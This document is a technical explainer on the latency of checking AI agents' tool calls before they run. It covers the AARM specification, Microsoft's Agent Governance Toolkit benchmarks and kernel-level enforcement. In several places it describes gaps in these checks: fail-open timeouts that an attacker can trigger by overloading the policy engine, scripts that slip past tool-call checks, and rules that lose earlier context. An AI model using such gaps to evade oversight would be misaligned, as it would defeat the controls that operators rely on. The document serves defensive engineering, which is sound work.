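# Latency budgets for checking AI agents' actions before they run

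## What an action check costs and how its latency budget is set

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that read files, run shell commands, send email or change records in a database. The model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a request that names the tool and gives its arguments. The software around the model, called the runtime or harness, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. An action is any operation on the outside world that the agent requests. Before an action runs, an action check compares it with a policy, which is a set of rules about what the agent may do. The check then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person to decide.

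An agent must wait while its action is checked, so engineers give the check a latency budget, an amount of time that they divide among the parts of the check and usually state as a limit that 99% of checks must meet. The budget is meant to keep the agent fast and to discourage people from bypassing the check. Developers, operators or users may bypass a slow check by switching it off, skipping it for some actions or narrowing what it covers. These checks matter now because agents have broken into a real company's systems without them. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that the agents behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, had run without the second model that reviews risky tool calls in OpenAI's products. It also reported that in preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

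### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a repository, and the model requests the shell command `rm -rf build`, which deletes a directory. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes the path of such a request through a checking system for two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex:

1. Before running anything, the runtime fires a hook: it starts a separate checking program and hands over the tool's name and arguments.
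2. An adapter in that program rewrites the request into a common format, because the two agents describe their actions differently.
3. The policy engine, the component that takes a described action and a set of rules and returns a decision, goes through the rules in order and stops at the first match.
4. The program writes the action and the decision to disk and waits for the operating system to confirm the write.
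5. The program exits with a code that means "allow" or "block". The runtime then runs the command or drops it.

In a synchronous check, the action waits for a decision at the enforcement point, which here is the hook. Zhou ran eight scripted cases on the real Claude Code and Codex programs, covering shell commands and file writes with permission granted and denied. None of the denied actions changed the file system.

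A check can hold only the actions that pass through it. If an agent writes a script and then asks to run it, a check on the tool call examines only the run command, which can look harmless whatever the script does. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured this gap with 190 recorded agent runs, 114 of which broke a rule. Three checks that worked on prompts or tool calls caught 34–40% of the violations. The team's own system, which enforces rules inside the operating system's kernel, caught 77%. It also added little delay, with the median time to open a file rising from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds when 100 rules were loaded. Most published timings, though, are for checks at the tool call, which have narrower coverage.

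### Where the time goes

When analyzing timing, it is more useful to divide a check by what it has to wait for than by which component does the work. AARM, a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run, divides the work by component.

Intercepting an action can take longer than deciding whether to allow it. In Zhou's tests, the hook took a median of 142–145 ms to start and initialise the program with no policy present. Enforcing a policy added about 85 ms. The abstract gives the 85 ms figure, which fairly measures what the policy adds, but an agent with no hook would avoid the full delay of about 230 ms. A policy engine that runs inside the agent's own process avoids the start-up delay.

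Running the engine on another machine adds transport time. In the tests in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a local decision took between 0.006 and 0.030 ms, compared with 53 ms for a lookup in a cloud registry. The cloud figure comes from a different system doing different work, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the time the network adds.

Then the engine has to fetch the rules and, for many policies, the session context, which is what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) gives retrieval times for a policy of 5–50 microseconds from memory, 30–200 from the file system and 50–300 from Redis, an in-memory database. Session context grows as the task goes on, so the design in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) keeps a running summary of the earlier steps. The engine then doesn't have to reread the whole history at each action.

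Evaluating the rules is usually the fast part of a check. The mean decision time in *AgentWall* (2026), a policy layer for agents on a personal computer, was 0.198 ms. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, the overhead grows in proportion to the number of policies. If a policy depends only on the agent, the design evaluates it once, when an operator registers the agent, which shortens the list to check later.

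The longest delays come from scoring. Some systems compute a risk score, which estimates how dangerous an action is, or ask a language model for a verdict. In *Authenticated Workflows*, a fixed check, such as a search for personal data, adds 30–400 microseconds, while a check by a language model adds 150–500 ms. A language model generates its output piece by piece, so a longer answer can take much longer. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, ran two checking models on the same type of graphics processor. Llama Guard, which gives a bare "safe" or "unsafe" in about 3 tokens (word fragments), took 0.15 s per action. Their own model wrote about 78 tokens, including a reason and sometimes a question for the user, and took 1.57 s. The models also differ in size, so output length is not the only variable, but the slower model is the smaller one.

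The audit record is easy to overlook, and writing it often takes longer than checking the rules. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports median times from a working financial product of 1.27 ms for the access decision, 3.68 ms for a data-leak scan and 6.34 ms for writing the record to a database, though the last figure rests on only 20 measurements. The local decision in *aiAuthZ* includes two encrypted database writes and still finishes within 0.030 ms, so those writes can hardly have waited for a disk. *Authenticated Workflows* states openly that it writes the log in the background, off the critical path. This saves milliseconds, but a crash could destroy the record of an action that has already run. Zhou instead withholds permission until the record is safely on disk.

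### Percentiles and the tail

The p50, or median, is the time within which half of all checks finish; the p95 and p99 are the same measure for 95% and 99% of checks. Tail latency is the time the slowest few per cent of checks take, which is not visible in a mean. Suppose 980 of 1,000 checks take 5 ms and the other 20 take one second, perhaps because the engine was reloading its rules. The mean is 24.9 ms, although no check took that long or close to it. The p50 and p95 are both 5 ms, and the stalls appear only in the p99, which is one second.

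A percentile also needs enough timings to be reliable. In *AgentWall* the p95 and the maximum are both 0.745 ms, from a single file read. Under the common nearest-rank rule, the p95 always equals the maximum when there are fewer than 20 timings. A p99 needs at least 100 timings before it can differ from the maximum, and many more before it is stable. Zhou took 200 pairs of timings per agent and published medians and means but no p99, which was sensible because a p99 at that size would have depended on the two slowest runs.

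Agents make the tail more important than it looks, because one task contains many checks. By definition a single check has a 99% chance of finishing within the p99. If the checks are independent, the chance that all *n* checks in a task do so is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and therefore:

P(at least one check slower than the p99) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each check has a 1% chance of being delayed, a task with 10 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one delay. That chance rises to 33% for 40 actions and 63% for 100.

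By the same formula, for 99% of 100-action tasks to have no slow checks, each check must finish in time with probability *q*, where *q*¹⁰⁰ = 0.99, so *q* ≈ 0.9999. The team therefore has to control roughly the p99.99 latency of single checks, which allows one miss in 10,000. It needs tens of thousands of timings to estimate that latency.

Real stalls tend to cluster, because an overloaded server slows several checks in a row, so slow checks are not independent as the formula assumes. Clustering leaves the average number of slow checks per task unchanged but concentrates them in fewer tasks. The formula therefore overstates how many tasks are delayed and understates how long those delays are. The p99.99 rule still holds, because the chance of at least one miss in 100 checks cannot exceed 100 × 0.01%, or 1%, whether or not the misses are independent.

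Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso of Google made the general argument about web services in *The Tail at Scale* (2013). In their example, a server typically answers in 10 ms but has a p99 of one second. A request that must collect answers from 100 such servers at once takes more than a second 63% of the time. An agent that runs 100 checks has the same 63% chance that at least one will exceed the p99, but the effect on waiting time differs. The web request waits for the slowest of its parallel answers, so one stall determines the total wait, while an agent that acts step by step waits for the sum of its checks, so one stall adds only its own length.

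Much of the diagnosis in "The Tail at Scale" also applies to policy engines. Programs on a shared machine compete for its processor and network, background jobs interrupt other work, and queues form. "The Tail at Scale" also warns that a cache does not directly reduce tail latency unless everything the application needs is guaranteed to fit in it, so a vendor's cached policy decisions may not fix slow checks. One remedy it proposes is the hedged request, in which the client sends a copy of a late request to a second server and uses whichever answer arrives first. In a Google benchmark, this cut p99.9 latency from 1,800 ms to 74 ms with 2% more requests. An operator who runs several copies of a policy engine could do the same, as long as the two copies do not both enter the action in the audit record.

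Dividing a budget among the parts of a check brings a further trap, because the percentiles of successive steps do not add up. Take two independent steps that each normally last 1 ms and occasionally stall for 100 ms:

| Chance that a step stalls | p99 of each step | Sum of the two p99s | True p99 of both steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 100 ms | 200 ms | 101 ms |
| 0.8% | 1 ms | 2 ms | 101 ms |

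In the first row, the sum is far too high because the two steps almost never stall in the same check. In the second row, each step stalls too rarely to affect its own p99, but at least one of them stalls in 1.6% of checks, so the sum is too low by a factor of fifty.

The mean latencies of a check's parts add up to the mean for the whole check. The parts' chances of overrunning their allotments add up to an upper bound on the chance that the whole check exceeds the sum of those allotments. If each of five parts overruns in at most 0.2% of checks, the whole check exceeds the sum in at most 1%. A team can therefore set each allotment at that part's p99.8 and use the sum as an upper bound on the total's p99, though it will usually be higher than the true p99. Timing the whole check from end to end is simpler, and the team then needs the timings of the parts only to find out which one to fix.

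### A worked budget

The following budget is illustrative. A task consists of 40 sequential actions, and the model takes 4 seconds to produce each one, which makes 160 seconds of model time. Four seconds is realistic because Chen and colleagues measured 3.75 seconds per step for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Zheng and colleagues use 2–10 seconds per model turn. The table excludes the tools' running time.

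| Time per check | What might take that long | Added over 40 actions | Share of model time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | rules in the agent's own process | 4 ms | 0.0025% |
| 50 ms | a request to a policy service over a network | 2 s | 1.25% |
| 1.2 s | a model judge, a language model that decides whether an action is acceptable | 48 s | 30% |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 500, but this amounts to only two seconds in a task of nearly three minutes, which few people watching the agent would notice. If the concern is users' patience, a policy engine that takes 0.1 milliseconds per check has little advantage over one that takes 50 milliseconds. The faster engine's speed matters more when hundreds of agents share it.

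If a judge checked every action at the 1.57 s that Chen and colleagues measured for their own model, 40 checks would add 63 seconds. They describe the delay per check, which is 42% of the agent's own time per step, as "well within the budget of an interactive agent loop". But they measured 277 tool calls and no users, so their data don't show whether people would put up with the wait.

The shares also depend on the model's speed. If a faster model needed half a second per action, its 40 actions would take 20 seconds. The 50 ms check would then add 10% to the length of the task, and the judge would more than triple it.

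### Setting the target

A latency target depends first on who is waiting. A developer watching a terminal notices pauses, while an overnight batch job can tolerate long checks as long as it finishes by morning. *Strategic performance planning and measurement*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns against setting a single latency target for interactive and batch agents, because doing so means overspending on some agents and setting an unreachable goal for others. It also recommends splitting the end-to-end budget by phase, so that engineers can see which phase has drifted from its budget.

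Some teams set a relative limit. The evaluation plan in *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions on agents, limits p95 overhead to 5% of the tools' median running time for decisions that involve no person. The plan has no measurements yet. The time this allows depends on the baseline. For a tool that runs for 100 ms, the limit is 5 ms, which is enough for local rules but not for a call to a distant server. If the baseline were instead a 4-second model turn, the limit would be 200 ms, and a network call would fit easily.

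The number of actions in sequence then determines how long each check can take. A team that accepts 8 extra seconds on the 40-action task can allow an average of 200 ms per check, but only 40 ms if the task grows to 200 actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) puts a session at dozens to hundreds of tool calls, and a check that reasons about the task and the origin of each argument at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. According to the paper, a team can save time by switching off checks for low-stakes calls, reusing old decisions without looking at the context again, or checking calls in batches, but each of these leaves an opening for an attacker.

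Expected load matters because a check that is quick on an idle machine may have to queue on a busy one. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the mean response time is the check's own running time divided by the fraction of time the server is idle. A 50 ms check therefore takes 100 ms on average when the server is busy half the time and 500 ms when it is busy 90% of the time. Benchmarks often fail to measure this delay. *Persona-Execution Separation* reports no slowdown with 50 simultaneous checks, but each check ran through its own instance, so they never competed for the shared audit ledger. Zhou confirmed that 20 simultaneous hooks produced one intact log because they took turns holding a lock, but does not report how long the last one waited.

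A team also has to choose what happens when a check times out. A system that fails closed blocks the action, and a system that fails open lets it run. Rare slow checks add little to the total running time, but they can do harm under either policy. If a team sets the timeout at the p99 and fails closed, a third of its 40-action tasks will have at least one action blocked by a timeout, even if the action was harmless. Setting the timeout at the p99.99 cuts that share to 0.4%, but each stalled check then holds up the agent for longer. If the team fails open at the p99, one action in a hundred runs without a decision, or more if an attacker slows the policy engine down, for instance by flooding it with requests. Such an attacker can also choose which action runs unchecked.

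## The AARM specification: what a complete check must do

How long a check takes depends on what it must do before the action can run. The Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) specification sets out those duties in nine requirements, R1 to R9. Herman Errico, who worked on it at Vanta, a compliance software company, published it in February 2026. A system must meet R1 to R6 for the basic conformance level, AARM Core, and all nine for the higher level, AARM Extended. None of the requirements limits how long a check may take.

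### Who maintains it and who conforms

In April 2026, Vanta donated AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards. Version 1.0 now appears under the Alliance's name. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026) presents this version as a stable specification, but the Alliance, in *AARM* (2026), described the framework as a work in progress and warned against overstating its maturity. The Alliance has also drafted *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, a paper on fitting AARM into its wider framework for governing agents. Peer review closed on 10 July 2026, and the Alliance lists the final version as forthcoming.

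Companies can join AARM's *Builder Registry* as "aligned", which requires no testing, or as "conformant", which requires testing. Errico (2026), in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, counted 42 listed companies in April, three of them conformant (Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal). In August, Airia (2026), which sells software for managing AI in companies, announced that it had also achieved conformance and said fewer than ten platforms worldwide had done so. Its press release gives no timings.

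The AARM conformance review wouldn't necessarily produce any performance measurements. As Errico describes it, an AI agent interviews the vendor for about an hour and demands a screenshot or document for every "yes", and the working group then reviews the submission. This can establish that a system has the required parts, but a screenshot of a policy engine doesn't show how it performs under load. Conformant companies must also commit to ongoing benchmarking, though Errico doesn't specify what they have to measure.

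### What the six core requirements add to a check

In one of the specification's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database and then tries to email customer data to an outside address. It is allowed to query the database and to send email, so a check that evaluated each action alone would let both through.

**R1 (interception)** requires the system to hold every action before it runs and be able to block it. This delays every action, including harmless ones. The delay can be the largest part of a simple check's latency, as it was in Zhou's tests.

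**R2, session context.** The system must remember the original request, when it is available, along with the earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. The specification writes the context after action *n* as

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

where *aₙ* is the action, *oₙ* is its output and *δₙ* stands for signals derived from them, such as a flag that the agent has read personal data. Much of this work can happen outside the check. Once a tool has returned its output, the system can scan it for personal data while the model writes its next request, which took 4 seconds in the worked budget above. The scan delays the agent only if it is still running when the next action arrives.

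Under R2, if the system has no label, pattern or rule to classify some data, it must treat the data as having the highest sensitivity level in use. Skipping a scan to save time would therefore lead to more blocked actions and more requests for approval.

**R3, policy and intent evaluation,** requires the engine to compare the action with fixed rules and with the session context, but it doesn't require a language model. In the email example, the deciding rule blocks messages to outside recipients once the context contains personal data. Such a rule reads one flag, so it can be quick however long the session has run.

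The order of evaluation affects how long a check takes. Some actions, such as deleting a production database, are forbidden whatever the context, and the engine can deny them at the first matching rule. If the fixed rules permit an action, the engine still has to check whether it conflicts with the context, as in the email example. Permitted actions, which are presumably most of an agent's work, therefore need more checking than those the fixed rules forbid.

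**R4, five decisions.** The engine must be able to allow, deny or modify an action, ask a person about it, or defer it. Choosing among five outcomes instead of two adds almost no latency, but asking a person or deferring the action can leave the agent waiting for a long time.

**R5 (signed receipts)** requires the system to produce a cryptographically signed record of each action, so that an auditor can detect later changes to the record. The record must include the action, the context, the identities involved, the decision and the outcome. The outcome doesn't exist until the tool has run, so the system can't complete the receipt during the check. It can save the decision first, as Zhou's program does, but R5 doesn't require this, so a system that writes its records in the background could also conform.

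**R6 (identity)** requires the system to tie each action to the person the agent works for, the service account, the particular agent, the session and the privileges in force. The system must also confirm that these identities are current and have not been revoked. If it has to query an identity server, that network request could take far longer than evaluating the rules. Caching the answer avoids most of these requests, but a revoked account then keeps working until the cached answer expires.

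In the shorter text of version 1.0, Errico requires only a verifiable cryptographic link between each receipt and the agent that acted, and does not mention revocation. A system could meet that wording without any lookup, so the latency R6 adds depends on which text a builder follows.

### The five decisions and their time scales

| Decision | What happens to the action | What the agent waits for |
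|---|---|---|
| ALLOW | It runs unchanged | The policy engine |
| DENY | It does not run | The policy engine |
| MODIFY | It runs with changed arguments | The policy engine, including the rewriting |
| STEP_UP | The system holds it for a person's approval | The person |
| DEFER | The system holds it until it can reach a confident decision | More information, another check or a person |

STEP_UP suits actions that the rules deny by default but the user seems to have asked for. For example, if a user tells the agent to clean up yesterday's test data, the context supports deleting those records, and the engine may allow the deletion or ask a person to confirm it.

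The engine returns DEFER when it lacks the grounds to decide. The specification's example is an agent that starts changing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance window after an ambiguous request. The engine must defer an action if a rule refers to context that the session doesn't yet contain, or if two rules of equal priority conflict. If the engine computes a confidence score, it must also defer when the score is below the operator's threshold.

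These two decisions don't fit a p99 target. Suppose the engine always answers within 1 ms but sends 2% of actions to a person, who takes 30 seconds to reply. The p99 of the total wait is then 30 seconds, and no improvement to the engine would change it. If the engine sends only 0.5% of actions to the person, the p99 falls back to 1 ms, but a 40-action task still waits an average of 6 seconds for approvals and 40 ms for the engine. It is better to set the p99 target for the time until the engine issues a decision, and to track separately how often it escalates and how long those cases take to resolve.

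Deferral can also hold up later actions. The system must defer any action that needs the output of a deferred action, but should let independent actions go ahead. This exception is of limited help to an agent that works one step at a time, because it usually needs each result before it can write its next request. An operator must also cap the number of deferred actions in a session, and the system denies further actions once the session exceeds the cap.

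Both kinds of hold need a timeout. When a deferral times out, the system must deny the action by default and must never let it run. When a human approval times out, denial is only recommended. Under that recommendation, an agent that needs approval at 3 a.m. will probably have its action denied, however fast the policy engine is.

The specification lists fatigue from approvals and deferrals as an unsolved problem. Too many interruptions make the system unusable, and too few let dangerous actions through. This resembles the argument that slow checks lead people to bypass them, but it concerns the number of interruptions, and the specification gives no data on how users react.

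### The section on performance

AARM's section on performance and scalability gives estimates and advice on latency, throughput, context growth and the overhead of receipts, but no measurements. It leaves measuring these across different designs and workloads to future studies.

Matching an action against static rules is the best-known kind of policy check and the fastest. It can take less than a millisecond if the engine uses compiled rules or a hash lookup, which finds an entry without searching a list. That figure is plausible given the timings in *AgentWall*, but it covers only the matching of forbidden actions. A complete AARM check also needs time to intercept the action, confirm identities, consult the context and write a record.

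Evaluation that uses the context takes longer in proportion to the size of the context and the complexity of the policy. For an illustration, suppose that an engine rereads the whole history at each check, and that each action in the history takes 0.05 ms to read:

| Actions in the session | Time for the last check | Total for all checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 ms | 2.75 ms |
| 100 | 5 ms | 0.25 s |
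| 1,000 | 50 ms | 25 s |

A session that is ten times longer takes about a hundred times as long to check, because there are ten times as many checks and each takes ten times as long on average. An operator could therefore learn almost nothing about 1,000-action sessions from a p99 measured on 10-action sessions. The specification recommends, but doesn't require for conformance, that builders benchmark with 10 to 1,000 actions per session and document the highest rate of actions their system can sustain, since gateways and in-process checks may add significant overhead at high rates.

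For sessions of hundreds of actions, the specification suggests summarising the context or evaluating only a recent window of it. A window of the last 50 actions would miss customer records that the agent read 200 actions ago, so the check would allow the email to an outside address. A summary that kept the flag for personal data would let the check catch the email, but only if the designer had foreseen the need for that flag. The specification leaves open the trade-off between complete context and fast evaluation.

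The largest estimate is for R7, one of the optional requirements, which asks the system to measure how far the agent has drifted from its task. The system can turn both the original request *r₀* and the current action *aₙ* into embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The semantic distance between them is

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

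The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, which makes the distance zero. Computing embeddings may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds per action, depending on the model and hardware. At 100 ms, this step alone would take at least a hundred times as long as a sub-millisecond rule match. A system that meets AARM Extended could therefore be much slower than one that meets only AARM Core.

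The specification tells builders to consider caching the embeddings or computing them asynchronously. Caching works for the original request, which stays the same throughout the session, but each new action needs its own embedding unless it repeats an earlier one. If the system computes the distance in the background, the result may arrive too late to stop the action. A late result may be acceptable for gradual drift, which builds up over many actions, but it would not help against a sudden departure from the task, such as one email that leaks the customer database.

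According to the specification, signing receipts adds a constant overhead per action, and a busy system may need to sign them in batches or in the background while still enforcing each decision before the action runs. The overhead is constant only if the receipts stay about the same size, but R5 requires each receipt to contain the accumulated context at the time of the decision. A system that copies the whole context into every receipt has more data to prepare and sign with each action. It could instead store a short cryptographic fingerprint of the context log, if reviewers accept this as meeting R5.

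No version of AARM turns these estimates into a numerical latency target. Neither AARM's *Conformance Requirements* nor the summary in its public repository limits how long a check can take, so a system that took ten seconds to check each action could conform. The closest thing to a deadline is in R8, another optional requirement, which asks for records to reach security monitoring tools within seconds of an event. The Alliance's working group has benchmarks among its tasks, and version 2.0 could add a latency target, but the additions Errico lists for that version concern threats, groups of agents and long tasks.

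### Four places to put the check

The specification describes four architectures, which differ mainly in where the enforcement point sits. It rates them in words, with no timings behind the ratings:

| Architecture | Enforcement point | Latency overhead | Resistance to bypass | Session context | Conforms alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | A proxy between the agent and its tools | Medium | High | Limited | Yes |
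| SDK instrumentation | Code inside the agent's own program | Low | Medium | Full | Yes |
| Kernel monitor | The operating system's kernel | Very low | Very high | None | No |
| Vendor integration | A hook in the agent vendor's service | Medium | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | If the hooks are sufficient |

The kernel monitor has the best ratings for both speed and resistance to bypass, and the microsecond delays that Zheng and colleagues measured are consistent with its speed rating. It doesn't conform on its own because it monitors operations such as opening a file or a network connection, without any information about what the user asked for. It could block a connection to a known malicious address but couldn't determine whether an email suited the task. The specification therefore recommends it as a second layer behind one of the other designs.

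The gateway's high rating for resistance holds only for traffic that passes through it. Shell commands and local file access don't, so a gateway can't check a coding agent's `rm -rf build`. Code added inside the agent's program can check such actions and has direct access to the user's request, but it misses any action that takes a path without that code. The added code's low latency rating assumes that the rules are local. If it sends each action to a remote policy service, it has to wait for the network as a gateway does.

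Vendor integration is for agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers. The vendor calls the customer's policy service before each tool call and waits for its decision. Hooks that let a tool start before the evaluation ends do not conform to the specification. This excludes checks that run alongside the agent, at least for any tool that could take effect before the decision arrives.

The specification also advises against vendor integration if the latency requirements "cannot accommodate external policy evaluation". This is the only place where it gives latency as a reason to reject a design. However, a customer that controls neither the agent's code nor its network has no conformant alternative. Such a customer can add checks to the tools and interfaces it runs itself, but the agent's other actions remain unchecked.

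### Whether a conformant system may fail open

The specification is inconsistent about what happens when the policy engine does not respond. Under R1, a system must not have a fail-open mode that bypasses policy evaluation. Yet the description of SDK instrumentation lists failing open as a configurable option and only recommends failing closed. Vendors must also offer denial on timeout as a setting, which implies that they may offer other settings.

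The two passages are compatible if the chapter on architectures describes what builders can do and R1 restricts what they can call conformant. This seems the better reading, because R1 is a mandatory requirement and the SDK passage is a description. R1 would then be very strict, since a product with a fail-open mode would not conform even if its customers never switched the mode on. A builder might argue for a looser reading, under which a system may fall back on a local copy of the rules if it loses its remote policy service. That system would still evaluate a policy, but it would also need the session context to satisfy R3.

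A product that fails open could pass the specification's own test for R1, because the tester never stops or slows the policy engine. The tester sets up a rule that denies an action, submits a matching action and confirms that the system blocks it and issues a receipt, then does much the same for a deferral. The threat model also excludes attacks that overload the checking system, the obvious way to exploit a fail-open timeout, and leaves them to ordinary measures such as backup servers. A buyer can run the missing test by shutting down the policy service and submitting a harmless action. If the action runs without any evaluation, the product has the mode that R1 forbids.

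## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: what a p99 below 0.1 milliseconds measures

AARM sets no latency target, but vendors publish their own latency figures, and Microsoft's is among the lowest. On 2 April 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free, open-source software that developers add to their agents to check actions, establish identities and keep records. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* gives the p99 latency of the toolkit's policy engine as below 0.1 ms, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) repeated this the next day as a "reported" figure. Microsoft's measurements support the claim, but only for the part of a check that compares an action with rules already in memory.

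### A policy engine inside the agent's process

The example on the home page of Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* needs two lines of code and a short policy file. The developer wraps a tool in the function `govern`. One rule in the file denies any action that drops, deletes or truncates data, another holds emails until the security team approves them, and a default allows everything else. When the agent uses the tool, the wrapper passes the action to the policy engine, gets a decision, and either runs the tool or raises an error.

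The engine runs in the same process as the agent, so the agent gets a decision through an ordinary function call. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026), written by the toolkit's creator, notes that this design needs no proxy or other separate program.

The engine is also stateless, meaning that it retains nothing from one check to the next. Operators can run any number of copies without synchronizing them, and no check has to wait for a history lookup. But the engine can't detect a harmful combination of permitted actions. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and post to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel, and the engine would allow both steps. The engine is fast partly because it doesn't track session context, which AARM requires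 in order to catch this kind of leak.

### What Microsoft timed

Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) is dated two days after the release. Microsoft ran the Python version of the toolkit on a Windows 11 computer with a 13th-generation Intel Core i7 processor. It timed most operations 1,000 times, after 100 discarded warm-up runs. Everything ran inside one process, with no disk or network access.

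| What ran with each action | p50 | p99 | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.0005 ms | 0.0007 ms | 2,000,000 |
| Policy engine only | 0.0086 ms | 0.0321 ms | 103,315 |
| Full stack | 0.0690 ms | 0.4160 ms | 11,227 |

The full stack adds a trust score for the agent, a check of its privilege level and an audit record. In a separate test of the policy engine, median latency rose from 0.0054 ms with one rule to 0.0193 ms with 100 rules, and p99 latency from 0.0062 ms to 0.0629 ms. The engine's p99 stayed below the advertised 0.1 ms even with 100 rules, but the full stack's p99 was four times that limit.

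Writing the audit record takes 68% of the full stack's median time. The toolkit links the records through hashes, short fingerprints computed from their contents, so an auditor can detect later changes. Microsoft says most teams run the policy engine together with audit logging. The p99 for that combination is probably near 0.4 ms, because writing the audit record alone has a p99 of 0.44 ms.

Microsoft's documentation is unclear about this difference. In a diagram by Siddique, the label "< 0.1 ms" covers a policy check, a decision and an audit log. That is correct for the median, which is about 0.05 ms for the rules and the log together, but not for the p99. Microsoft also describes 0.1 ms as the full overhead for a single agent in a single process, but the p99 is that low only if the developer leaves out the audit log.

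A p99 from 1,000 runs is imprecise because it depends on the ten slowest runs. An audit write on its own had a p99 of 0.443 ms, but the full stack, which includes an audit write, had a p99 of 0.416 ms. Extra work can't have made the check faster, so the difference is almost certainly due to chance.

The throughput figures also suggest stalls that the percentiles miss. With ten rules, the engine made 102,017 decisions per second, or one every 0.0098 ms on average. That average is higher than the p99 of 0.0092 ms, so the ten slowest runs must have averaged at least 0.34 ms, more than 30 times the p99. This assumes that Microsoft calculated throughput by dividing the number of runs by the total time, as its figures for one rule suggest. No user would notice a stall of 0.34 ms, but in a slower system the percentiles could miss longer stalls in the same way.

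Microsoft's benchmark doesn't test concurrent checks. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party overview, lists 35,000 concurrent operations per second for the engine. The overview also gives a median of 0.012 ms for one rule, more than twice the benchmark's 0.0054 ms, so its figures probably come from a different test.

### What the figure leaves out

The benchmark starts timing after the engine has the action and the rules in memory. If a developer ran the engine from a hook like the one Zhou tested, starting the hook would take over 140 ms, thousands of times as long as the decision.

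Identity checks between agents on different machines add more latency. Microsoft estimates 1–3 ms to verify a signature, 1–10 ms for a network round trip and 10–50 ms for the first contact between two agents. It expects 5–50 ms per interaction in total, at least 50 times the 0.1 ms limit it advertises for the engine.

The figure also excludes writing a durable record to disk. */v1/authorize performance baseline (TASK-1313)*, the performance log of a small open-source gateway, reports 0.13 ms for evaluating the rules and 6.7 ms for the complete check, so the rules account for about 2% of the time. From reading the code, the developers attribute most of the rest to three database writes, which store the decision, an audit event and a receipt. They could not run a profiler on their test machine to measure this.

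The wait for human approval, which the example policy requires for every email, falls outside the figure too.

Microsoft is also replacing the engine it benchmarked. *Agent Control Specification* describes the policy layer for version 5.0 of the toolkit, a stateless engine written in Rust and now in public preview. Microsoft says the new engine can collect evidence from classifiers or model judges before it applies the rules. A check could then take a second even if the rules take microseconds. *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists separate timing records for collecting evidence and evaluating the policy, so developers can see which one causes a delay. Microsoft's descriptions of the new engine contain no timings.

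The new engine can catch the leak of the customer list if the agent's software includes the earlier database read in the complete snapshot of relevant context that it must send with every check. The engine stays stateless, but the surrounding software has to track the session, and the snapshot may grow with it. Developers can also place checks before and after every model call and every tool call. Using all four checks for each action, a 40-action task involves about 160 checks, so a budget of 1 ms per action leaves 0.25 ms for each check.

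### Moving the engine out of the process

An engine that runs outside the agents' processes can serve several agents and is hard for them to tamper with, but each request has to travel to the engine and back. AI Agent Assembly's *PolicyService CheckAction RPC* (2026) gives timings for a policy service on the same computer as its clients. PolicyLayer's *Policy Enforcement Latency* covers a commercial service that checks agents' payments over a network.

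| Where the engine runs | p50 | p99 | What the timing includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process (Microsoft) | 0.0086 ms | 0.032 ms | Rules |
| In another process on the same computer (AI Agent Assembly) | 0.144 ms | 0.803 ms | Request, rules and reply |
| On a server in the client's region (PolicyLayer) | 36 ms | 96 ms | Network, rules, spending totals and a second verification |

AI Agent Assembly used a remote procedure call (RPC), in which one program calls a function in another by sending it a message. With one client on an Apple M3 Max computer, round trips averaged about 80 microseconds. The project then sent a total of 1,000 requests per second from ten clients for a minute, which produced the figures in the table. The p99 was well within the project's target of 5 ms, although the slowest of the 60,000 requests took 10.89 ms.

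Besides evaluating rules, PolicyLayer's service retrieves a running total of the agent's spending, compares the payment with the limit, reserves the amount and issues a signed permission, which it verifies in a second step. Separate in-process engines can't enforce a spending limit shared by several agents on their own, because each would record only its own agent's payments. Some of the 96 ms therefore comes from maintaining shared state, not just from network distance.

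PolicyLayer's figures come from 1.2 million transactions by three customers over 90 days, whereas Microsoft and AI Agent Assembly ran tests on single computers. PolicyLayer also reports that an extra 5,000 km of distance adds 10–50 ms and that setting up an encrypted connection adds 50–100 ms to the first request. PolicyLayer fails closed if its service can't be reached. The default timeout for the first step is 5 seconds, about 70 times that step's reported p99.

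### Enforcing rules in the Linux kernel

The ActPlane system that Zheng and colleagues built moves the enforcement point into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. ActPlane uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, and enforces a rule in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a compiler turns the rules into compact tables and loads them into the kernel.
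2. ActPlane labels processes, files and network addresses. For example, a process that reads a file of secret keys receives that file's label.
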